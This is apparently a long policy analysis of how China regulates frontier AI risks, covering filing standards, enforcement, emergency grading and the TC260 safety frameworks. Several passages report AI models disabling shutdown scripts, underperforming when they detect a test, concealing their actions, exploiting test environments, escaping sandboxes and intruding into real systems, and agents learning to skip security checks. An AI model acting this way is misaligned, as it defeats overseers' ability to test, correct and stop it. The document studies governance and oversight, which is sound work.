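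Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, and on 12 August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. An index is not a probability, so this doesn't mean that a catastrophe had become several times more likely. The platform also changed versions between the two reports, which makes it risky to compare their figures directly. But a regulator would want to know about a rise of that size within a year, and the content tests for filing would not detect it.

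Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has examined some of the same risks in more depth. Version 1.5 of its risk analysis, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in February 2026, covers five areas: cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, and self-replication. The last three directly concern loss of control.

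The laboratory's tests are very different from a question bank. For cyberattacks, it built more complex scenarios than in its earlier work. For persuasion, it tested whether one language model could change another's position. For uncontrolled research and development, it studied what it calls "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they expand their own memory and collection of tools. An agent might, for example, record that skipping a security check made a task go faster, then skip the check on every later task. A test on the day of release would miss this habit, because the agent would develop it afterwards without being trained to. The laboratory also developed and tested countermeasures for these risks.

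The first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) covered seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, which Concordia evaluated for the laboratory. Version 1.5 covers five areas and omits those risks, so Concordia's platform is the better source on weapons. The first edition used yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risks, and no model it tested had crossed a red line. That finding is well over a year old and predates models such as Kimi K3.

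*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers another set of frontier-risk tests. Most of the researchers work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. China clearly has people who know how to build such evaluations. Shanghai AI Laboratory even helped draft TC260-003, and DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard.

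Foreign governments provide some of the most specific numbers. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes AISI's comparison of open and closed models on 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. AISI put recent open models four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. These tests are better evidence on dangerous capabilities than comparisons of general performance, but they cover only hacking.

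In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had broken out of an AISI sandbox for cyber tests, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). American models had also escaped from test environments, and in one of AISI's own routine evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Such tests carry risks that a question bank does not, so a regulator that required them would have to make sure that developers could run them safely. This is one reason to be careful about adding hacking tasks to the present standard and leaving each company to carry them out.

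### Whether a regulator has to see the results

No Chinese rule or standard on filing requires a developer to show the authorities the results of dangerous-capability tests. If a developer discovered before launch that its model could complete a 32-step attack on a company network, the developer could file the model without disclosing this finding, provided the model gave acceptable answers to the required questions.

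Reassessing a model after it changes does not reveal such a result either. Both standards call for developers to repeat their in-house assessment after "important" updates, and assessors under the 2025 standard check that the records exist, but the new assessment covers the same 31 risks as the old one.

Officials can read what Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory publish, but published tests usually cover models that are already available, so a warning may come too late. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, and envisage outside bodies and security researchers testing open models. Anthropic has advocated placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which China has not proposed.

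For now, much depends on what developers choose to do. In October 2026 Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Checking this would require running the same attack tasks on versions of the model from before and after the change, and trying as hard as possible to make both succeed. The filing standard does not require Moonshot to run that comparison or to hand over any results.

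## Monitoring, emergencies and penalties after release

Once a provider's service is open to the public, the 2023 measures on generative AI require it to remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also give users a way to complain and publish how, and how quickly, it will respond. Article 19 requires it to cooperate with inspections. If officials ask, it must explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and give them the technical and data support they need.

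Article 19 may be the CAC's most useful power over a dangerous model already in public use. Officials could read "technical support" as including logs of an agent's actions, or a version of the model without its usual safeguards. But they would need a reason to ask for these, and complaints are unlikely to provide one, because someone who gets good advice on growing a pathogen will keep quiet about it. Complaints are more likely to reveal harms such as a chatbot sending a child sexual messages, which a parent will report.

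The recommended standard used for filing, GB/T 45654-2025, also calls for monitoring and a rapid response to problems. In a note to the English version, CSET's translator says it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

Much of the supervision is informal. During a campaign in 2026, officials in Zhejiang gave each major platform its own compliance advice, and those in Guangdong met the main platforms regularly and followed up on individual apps, according to the CAC's notice of 2 September. The CAC also pressed four of the best-known AI services, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, to inspect themselves and get better at blocking content harmful to minors, according to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026). The CAC announced no penalties against them. Regulators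 could make the same kind of informal request about hacking.

### Fines and other sanctions

The AI rules themselves provide for low fines or none. The larger sums come from the general laws to which they refer.

| Rule or law | Main sanctions for companies |
|---|---|
| Recommendation provisions (2022) | Warning, public criticism and an order to correct; if the company refuses or the case is serious, a halt to updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
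| Deep synthesis provisions (2023) | Penalties in other laws and regulations |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Penalties in other laws; where none applies, a warning, public criticism and an order to correct, then suspension of the service |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026 | Up to 10 million yuan for the gravest failures to protect a network or stop prohibited information; for the latter, also closure of the website or app and loss of licences |
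| Personal Information Protection Law | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious violations |

Ten million yuan is about $1.4 million. Before the amendment, a company that failed to stop prohibited information risked a fine of at most 500,000 yuan. Managers who are directly responsible now face fines of up to 1 million yuan. If a chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, officials could perhaps treat the answer as prohibited information and fine the provider. But none of these provisions punishes a developer for failing to find out whether its model could give such an answer.

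A leading developer could absorb a fine of 10 million yuan far more easily than a few weeks without users. The classic example of this heavier penalty is Toutiao's removal from app stores in 2018. Huawei's store now checks an app's labels as well as its filing before listing it, according to the CAC's notice of 6 July.

The state also has power over companies beyond what the AI rules give it. Officials can summon executives for a talk, where they usually give them a warning and a list of things to fix. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, points out that the government is at once policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator.

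After the AI agent OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators moved to restrict it in state-owned firms and government agencies. The national computer emergency response team warned that the agent might misunderstand a user and delete emails or core production data. OpenClaw is open-source software that anyone can install, so officials focused mainly on its users. They acted on a small-scale risk of losing control before any disaster, using warnings and the state's authority over its own offices instead of the filing system.

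### What regulators punished in 2026

In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against misuse of AI. The first phase targeted weak content filters, poisoned training data, missing labels, and providers that had skipped filing or registration. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and 26,000 accounts, and removed over six million items of content. They also took down nine open-source datasets, without explaining what was wrong with them.

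The second phase concentrated on false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives totals of 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These figures must cover the second phase alone, since the first had already removed more items. The CAC's examples include accounts that turned classic novels into lurid AI videos, invented disaster scenes, or put public figures' faces on vulgar dances. Some platforms hosted agents that produced pornographic text. Officials penalized platforms that refused to correct this with warnings, fines, removal or closure.

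Some enforcement reached large companies. On 28 April officials summoned the operators of ByteDance's video editor Jianying, its companion app Maoxiang and its image and video generator Jimeng AI. The officials warned the operators and ordered them to correct their labelling, according to the technology news site DoNews.

On 15 September the CAC published ten recent enforcement cases, eight on ordinary security and privacy and two on AI. A Sichuan company ran a chatbot and image generator inside WeChat without labels or a security assessment, and officials ordered the service offline. A Jiangsu company ran two websites that relayed users' requests to several large models, also without an assessment. Officials warned the company and ordered it to correct the problem and discipline the people responsible.

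HexCode (2026), in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, singles out such relays as something companies should watch. Relays can also make catastrophic misuse harder to detect, because the model's developer may see only the relay's account and not the person behind each request. The developer is then less likely to notice that one user has spent a month asking about the same virus.

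None of the cases in these notices concerned a dangerous capability. The CAC came closest in July, when it cited the developer MiniMax as an example of good practice for detecting and blocking users who tried to write viruses and phishing software. The CAC publishes only a selection of its cases and may have handled others privately. But companies study these lists to learn what regulators punish, and from the 2026 lists they learn to check their labels and complete their security assessments.

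### The emergency guidelines

TC260 published draft guidelines on emergencies in generative AI services in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. The guidelines add no binding duties, but a company can break the Cybersecurity Law by mishandling an incident. In one of the September cases, officials fined a Shanghai electronics company that had neither activated an emergency plan nor promptly reported a break-in.

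The guidelines take their incident types from a general cybersecurity standard. LexisNexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) lists the main types as harmful content, data security and cyberattacks. A provider then grades the incident by the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the harm to society. The four grades are Level 1 ("especially major"), Level 2 ("major"), Level 3 ("significant") and Level 4 ("general"). AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of Level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of Level 2.

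Suppose the Hangzhou developer's chatbot starts telling users that a dam has burst. If the company has followed the guidelines, it already has a response team, has held drills and has a plan for each type and grade of incident. Automated monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs raises an alarm, and the team grades the incident. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*, the team reports an incident at Level 3 or above immediately, while a Level 4 incident goes through routine reporting. The team can suspend the service or retrain the model, and it runs tests before putting the service back online. Afterwards it reviews the incident and updates its plans.

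These steps would also suit an emergency caused by a dangerous capability, but the guidelines say very little about such emergencies. They mention AI that shares techniques for hacking or stealing data as an example of harmful content. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines do not mention loss of control or other kinds of dangerous misuse.

The grading would work badly for a loss of control that has not yet hurt anyone. If an agent copied itself to a rented server abroad and then did nothing, the company's service would still run, the company would have lost no money, and society would have suffered no visible harm. On a literal reading of the three criteria, this might be a Level 4 incident, which needs no immediate report. A sensible engineer would raise the alarm anyway, but the grading system should not depend on that. Grading some incidents by what they might lead to could fix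 this problem.

### Planning before the emergency

China's leaders have asked for more than this. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Two months earlier, the National Emergency Response Plan had listed AI security incidents among the areas for monitoring and prevention, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases.

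Zhang and colleagues compare these ambitions with the rules and find that pre-release assessments, monitoring and incident reporting provide a foundation, but mostly address harmful content and ordinary security. Measures to reduce catastrophic risk throughout research and development remain underdeveloped. In particular, nothing requires a developer to decide in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability.

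Their remedy is a frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer commits to particular safeguards if a model crosses a particular threshold. For example, a developer might commit to offering a model only to vetted customers and guarding its weights more closely once it can break into a company network unaided. The policy also specifies how and when the developer will test for that ability. Leading American companies have published such policies, and laws elsewhere now require them.

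Under the proposal, a developer would have to maintain a policy and pass dangerous-capability tests before the CAC accepted its filing. The policy would set several thresholds above the current model's abilities, so that the developer had a plan before a model reached them. Regulators could start with tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory has already built. For later stages of an emergency, Zhang and colleagues also suggest that cloud companies watch for signs that a model is replicating itself and cut off its hardware, and that developers suspend both internal and public access to a critically dangerous model.

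This would be a fairly small change to the filing procedure, and it would create a duty to look for dangers, which the present rules do not impose. There is a strong case for making it compulsory. Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues report that none has done so. Several foreign signatories have also failed to publish theirs. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

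Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these policies mainly catch risks that people can anticipate and measure, and that companies may under-report what they find. A condition on filing would also miss models kept in-house. They propose investigations that blame nobody, which are common in software engineering, but this is hard to reconcile with a regulator that orders companies to discipline individuals, because engineers who expect punishment have a reason not to report near misses.

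### Who could judge a model and who could stop it

Someone in government would have to read the results and act on them. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States: the people who know how to test frontier models often lack the power to regulate them, and the agencies that can regulate them lack the expertise to test them. In China, the gap looks roughly like this.

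| Body | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Can withhold a filing and order a public service corrected or taken offline | Specialist staff and a mandate to evaluate dangerous capabilities |
| Ministry of Public Security | Knowledge of cybercrime and powers over network security | A defined role in judging models before release |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence on weapons, espionage and foreign threats | A defined role in AI filing |
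| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Technical standards and links with industry | A mandate centred on frontier risk |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and similar institutes | Experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities | Power to order anything |

The CAC's knowledge reflects its history. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. China's AI safety association, CnAISDA, is a network of existing institutions, though it is sometimes mistaken for a national safety institute. It does not test models itself, but some of its members do. Zhang and colleagues report that one member, the government-affiliated research institute CAICT, examined fifteen Chinese code-writing models in 2025 and rated two as high-risk. CAICT was concerned, among other things, about how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. It can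 publish such findings but can't take a model off the market.

Testing models for weapons risks is also difficult because testers may need secret knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. In the United States, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society sees no sign that China's technical institutes have comparable links with the security services.

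The division is partly deliberate. Asia Society writes that Xi has spread responsibility for AI among senior leaders instead of creating a single chain of command, and frontier AI also affects growth, ideology, diplomacy and the military. Emergency planning is divided too. The industry ministry has its own emergency plan for data security incidents, which uses the same four grades as TC260's guidelines but puts the ministry in command. If thieves stole a developer's model weights, the company might have to work out whether this was a data incident for the ministry, a cybersecurity incident for the CAC, a crime for the police, or all of them.

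A sufficiently alarming case would probably overcome this. The CAC answers to a party commission in which Cai Qi, effectively Xi's chief of staff, holds a position. Asia Society expects warnings about AI from the CAC to reach the top leadership quickly. The leadership could then order every ministry to cooperate. But someone would first have to recognise the danger and write the warning.

### Stopping a model quickly

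China's government is arguably better placed than most to shut down a dangerous service. The CAC knows who provides each filed chatbot, and it can order the chatbot offline and have app stores remove it. A provider is unlikely to resist. The enforcement notices don't record how long any shutdown took, but carrying out such an order should take no more than a few hours. If a criminal were using a hosted model to attack hospitals, the provider could cut off both the model and the criminal's account. The state could also tell China's cloud companies to look for copies of the model on their own machines.

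That speed helps only after someone notices the problem, and the September cases are not encouraging. The Shanghai electronics company had ignored a weak administrator password since 2020, and attackers used it in April 2026. Officials ordered a hospital in Henan to fully correct its security, then returned and found 700 remaining vulnerabilities, 73 of them high-risk and exploitable. Inspectors know how to look for failures like these. A model that hid its actions from its own developer would be much harder to spot, and an order to the developer would not recall weights that others had already copied.

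The time available to respond also depends on the type of attack. A novice who needs months of coaching to grow a pathogen gives a provider many chances to notice, and a shutdown halfway through could prevent the attack. An AI agent breaking into a poorly defended network may finish before anyone has graded the incident. For that kind of attack, safeguards must be in place before release, or the provider's own monitoring must stop the agent without waiting for an official order.

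## How catastrophic risks entered China's safety frameworks and standards

China's binding AI rules hardly mention weapons or loss of control, but TC260, the standards committee, has written about both since 2024. It published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, version 2.0 in September 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2026. Each version classifies AI risks and proposes countermeasures. The frameworks aren't binding, but TC260 also writes the standards that officials use as a benchmark for filing, so developers could later have to test for risks that the frameworks describe.

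The CAC guides work on the AI Safety Governance Framework, and many organisations contribute. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the acknowledgments of version 2.0 include Alibaba, Huawei, leading research laboratories and the most influential technical bodies close to the government. The official notice of the newest version, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the CAC's data and technology centre among the contributors.

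### Loss of control

In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future loss of control, in which AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times. In version 2.0, it added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence could trigger such a loss, and it introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary later published on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

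The newest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is much more concrete. Its list of risks includes models that acquire system privileges without permission in order to finish a task, bypass safeguards, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script after users told them to shut down, and carried on working. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Others exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems outside.

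TC260 lists this behaviour among the inherent flaws of models, alongside hallucinations. It still places a complete escape from human control among what it calls derivative risks, such as effects on society and the environment. The distinction matters in practice because developers can test an existing model for a flaw, but not for a sudden leap in intelligence that has yet to happen. TC260 also writes that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations. That problem extends to the committee's own content tests, which rely on models behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

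The preface to 3.0 also raises recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. TC260 sees signs that this has begun and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. Recursive self-improvement would happen mostly inside a developer's own laboratory, where the 2023 measures on generative AI do not apply.

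### Weapons, cyberattacks and open models

Version 1.0 of the framework already covered the possibility of malicious actors gaining access to knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In version 2.0, TC260 warned more specifically that extremists and terrorists might acquire such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training a modern model inevitably involves dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and military uses.

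The countermeasure in 2.0 is to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training set. The filing standard does not require this. Excluding the data would also do little about the route that TC260 itself describes, because a model that never saw a virology paper in training could still find one online and explain it to a novice. The principles of 3.0 call for research into agreed guidelines on "catastrophic risks" from AI and for timely action against risks to human survival. Both phrases are broad enough to include weapons.

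Version 3.0 has a separate section on cyberattacks. TC260 writes that attackers can now order a complex attack in ordinary language, and that defences based on fixed rules and known samples may fail structurally. It also describes agents that attack without any malicious user. An agent with a legitimate task, such as collecting figures for a report, might break into a database that it lacks permission to open. If it is allowed to use the network and run programs, a single reasoning error could lead to a real intrusion. Real events probably prompted some of this new detail. The Straits Times reports that in July 2026 escaped OpenAI agents carried out an intrusion, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face investigated with the help of a Chinese model.

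TC260 first discussed open models in version 2.0 of its framework. Sheehan and Singer describe that discussion as the first authoritative Chinese treatment of the risks of open weights, after years in which the government had mostly encouraged them. TC260 warned that flaws in a base model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models". It proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying and which would not stop criminals from training such models. In 3.0, TC260 adds that other people can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them. Version 3.0 also sets out prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models, according to a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*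 (2026).

### Circuit breakers and risk grades

The best-known proposal for dealing with loss of control is the circuit breaker in 2.0, a mechanism that would stop an AI system in an extreme situation. TC260 also proposed "one-click control" and a system to ensure that humans keep the final decision at critical stages. The examples in 3.0 show how hard it is to build such controls well. If a model can edit its own shutdown script, a breaker on the same machine offers little protection. The breaker would have to be somewhere the model can't reach, perhaps in the cloud provider's controls or the power supply.

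The safety guidelines in 3.0 address model development separately from deployment, operation and use, so they apply at an earlier stage than most of the binding duties. TC260 also added a nine-page appendix on managing the risks of agents. Wen Yuheng, a law professor who discussed the new version on state television, said agents' actions in virtual space can now affect the physical world (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026).

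The system for grading risks may prove more important than any single countermeasure. TC260 introduced it in version 2.0 of the framework and gives it a three-page appendix in 3.0. It grades a risk by the AI system's level of intelligence, the setting in which people use it and the scale of use, then matches safeguards to the grade. Sheehan and Singer find the version in 2.0 "high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Sector regulators, such as those for health or finance, are meant to adapt the grading system to their fields.

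Grading a model by its level of intelligence is a big departure from the public-opinion test, which depends on a service's audience. The developer in Hangzhou that keeps its strongest model for fifty of its own engineers doesn't have to file it, because it isn't offered as a public service. Under the grading system, the model would score very high on intelligence and very low on scale, and its setting would look risky if it could run code on the company's computing cluster. A regulator who averaged the three factors might still call it a moderate risk, while one who let a single extreme factor decide would put it near the top. The second method is clearly better for catastrophic risk, because one copy of a model is enough for an escape.

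### How a framework becomes binding

A risk must usually appear in several documents before companies have a duty to address it. TC260 describes the risk in a framework, then lists a standard for it in a plan. A working group drafts the standard, and the authorities issue it as mandatory or recommended, though a recommended standard can also affect filing. The CAC can also write a departmental rule at any point, even without a standard.

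The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a comparable voluntary document, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and rules much faster, and their main evidence is the labelling of AI-generated content.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | The deep synthesis provisions take effect and require visible and hidden marks |
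| September 2024 | TC260 releases framework 1.0 |
| January 2025 | TC260 releases a draft plan of 24 current and future standards to implement 1.0 |
| March 2025 | The CAC releases its labelling measures, together with a mandatory standard |
| September 2025 | The measures and the standard take effect |

Labelling went from framework to binding standard in less than a year, but it would be a mistake to expect the same pace for frontier risks such as weapons. Labels had already been a legal duty for well over a year when TC260 wrote the framework (first row), and what remained was to settle the format and make platforms check for them. The CAC was already responsible for the subject, and the technical means existed. A duty to test models for help with biological weapons would be new, and it would need testers with specialist and perhaps secret knowledge.

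Frontier risks have entered China's safety frameworks and standards at different speeds. Two issues of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* are the sources for most of the steps below. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes the plan of January 2025, and a later issue lists TC260's drafting priorities for 2026.

| Subject | Steps after the framework |
|---|---|
| Misuse for cyberattacks | Some standards already approved or in development in January 2025 |
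| Agent safety | Planned in January 2025; a drafting priority in April 2026; voluntary guidelines in July 2026 |
| Safety guardrails | Guide proposed in January 2025, partly to address loss of control; a drafting priority in April 2026 |
| Risk grading | Call for organisations to help draft a standard in September 2025; a drafting priority in April 2026 |
| Emergency response | Voluntary guidelines in September 2025 |
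| Loss of control | New standards planned in January 2025; not a separate priority in April 2026 |
| Weapons knowledge | Not among the plan's frontier items in Concordia's account, or among the 2026 priorities |

None of these steps has produced a binding duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Standards have advanced furthest on agents, probably because OpenClaw gave officials an urgent reason to act and because many of the risks, such as leaked passwords, are ordinary security problems that TC260 knows well. Standards have hardly advanced on weapons, and in one respect they have gone backwards, because the 2025 filing standard has no equivalent of the 2024 passage on biological and chemical weapons, even though the frameworks now discuss these risks in more detail.

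The committee is now better equipped to change this. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety, a subject it had previously handled together with quantum computing and other new technologies. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group. Its vice-chairs come from the national computer emergency response team, a police research institute, the government-affiliated institute CAICT and a state centre for evaluating information security. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the first meeting. The group could bring together some of the technical and security expertise that the CAC lacks. One of its first jobs will probably be to revise the standards plan, which TC260 had not yet updated for 2.0 when the group began work.

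Testing is another bottleneck. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September that China still needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that another contributor described a planned system of company self-assessment, checks by outside bodies and spot checks by regulators. If regulators used capable testers for the spot checks, developers would find it much harder to omit unwelcome results.

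The first tests to be developed may cover risks other than catastrophic ones. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that in July 2026 the authorities began to build a safety benchmark for large models that addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

### What leaders and ministries said in 2026

Chinese leaders talked about loss of control far more openly in 2026 than before. In June, Premier Li Qiang told the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian that humanity could lose control of AI if governments were slow to regulate it, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). In July, Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time. He said AI should always remain under human control and that countries must "constantly refine measures to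 forestall loss of control". The translation is from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that campaigns on AI risk.

Xi also called for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Two months later, TC260 repeated this list in the same order in 3.0's principle on loss of control, which ends with the same demand for human control. The leadership had asked for some of these systems in 2025, so the wording was not entirely new. Still, the overlap shows that officials quickly copy what Xi says about AI into technical documents, though not that anyone has built the systems.

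In September, several parts of the state issued warnings within a few days of each other. AI Safety in China reported on 10 September that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay on 13 September, and TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework the next day.

The minister's priorities differ from TC260's. The essay lists six risks: threats to political security, more powerful cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, foreign technology controls that hold other countries back, strain on the governance of society, and changes in warfare. Loss of control and biological weapons are not on the list, although either could fall under a broader heading. The section on cyberattacks names two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that hacking is becoming an industrial process of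 "AI against AI". Its concern is with dangerous capabilities in foreign models that someone might use against China, so a Chinese developer could conclude that its own models are part of the defence.

On the day 3.0 came out, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun rebuked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, over an essay on AI safety that described a race between democratic and authoritarian states, according to Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*. The ministry dismissed American proposals to slow development as "fearmongering". When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow down, according to Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*.

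### What companies have promised

Companies can act on a framework before any standard requires it. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance's AI Safety Commitments. They promised to fund safety teams, test their models rigorously (including by having people try to make them misbehave), protect data and infrastructure, become more transparent, and support research on frontier safety. Concordia AI considered this the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese industry had taken. In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on AI agents, according to AI Safety in China.

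The 2024 commitments put much less weight on risk thresholds than the pledges companies made at the Seoul summit earlier that year. A developer can have a safety team and test its models without deciding which results would stop a release. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI addressed this with the yellow and red lines in their July 2025 risk management framework. The laboratory has applied them in its own tests, but it can't make DeepSeek or Alibaba adopt them. The laboratory's director now leads TC260's working group, so the red lines could plausibly become part of a national standard.

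It is unclear how far the companies have kept their promises. CAICT, which works closely with the alliance, asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and test data sets. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risks, and referred to the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Voluntary pledges usually get less follow-up than this, but the answers were meant for a collection of best practices, so they are unlikely to show which companies have done nothing.

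AI Safety in China reported in the autumn of 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department and that the developer of GLM-5.3 had released the model in stages. Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But in 2025 the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had still not delivered the safety frameworks they had promised, and DeepSeek had not published the tests it reportedly ran. On this evidence, companies do more about safety than they publish, and outsiders can't check most of it.

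CAICT's own tests could help, but they have been narrower than its plans. In 2025 it published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models. In February 2026 it expanded its safety benchmark to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China found that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and that early results were for agents that run on users' devices. Many of those agents did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT has historically published its results without naming the models, so customers can't use them to avoid the worst ones.

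### Whether the frameworks forecast regulation

Sheehan and Singer asked whether Framework 2.0 was written mainly for a domestic or a foreign audience. The frameworks are a rough guide to future standards if TC260 writes them for Chinese ministries and developers. If it writes them for foreigners, they are better understood as diplomacy, and the passages on catastrophic risk may never affect a Chinese company.

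Some evidence supports the diplomatic reading. According to the introduction in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the purpose of 1.0 was to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments and others. TC260 also publishes an official English text of each version. In 3.0, TC260 promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for international governance and lists other countries' export controls among the risks to AI's supply chain. A Chinese company can't do much about those controls, so TC260 presumably wrote that passage with foreign governments in mind.

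Sheehan and Singer nevertheless conclude that the main audience is domestic. TC260 released 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China brought a different initiative. Version 3.0 came out at the opening of the same annual event. Standards had also followed from 1.0 within months. Wen, the law professor, said in 杭州网's report that the framework isn't compulsory but gives regulators a yardstick for measuring companies. A company that ignores a framework its regulator helped to write is taking a risk, so 3.0 may influence behaviour even if no standard follows.

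The fact that a document was written for a domestic audience doesn't show how much weight officials give to safety when it conflicts with growth. In 3.0, TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" and, in the same sentence, makes preventing risks the starting point and goal of the work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. It also notes that China's official arms control paper raised the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals but no other AI-driven risks from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks.

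Some American analysts are more sceptical. Hart told Axios that Beijing had used earlier talks on AI safety mainly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge (*Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said China had little willingness to make and keep robust international commitments (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*). Both may be right about China's diplomacy, but this is weak evidence about its domestic rules. A government can distrust American proposals, refuse to slow down, and still want to know whether a model made in Hangzhou can attack a Chinese power grid. The party also has its own reasons to fear an AI system that nobody controls.

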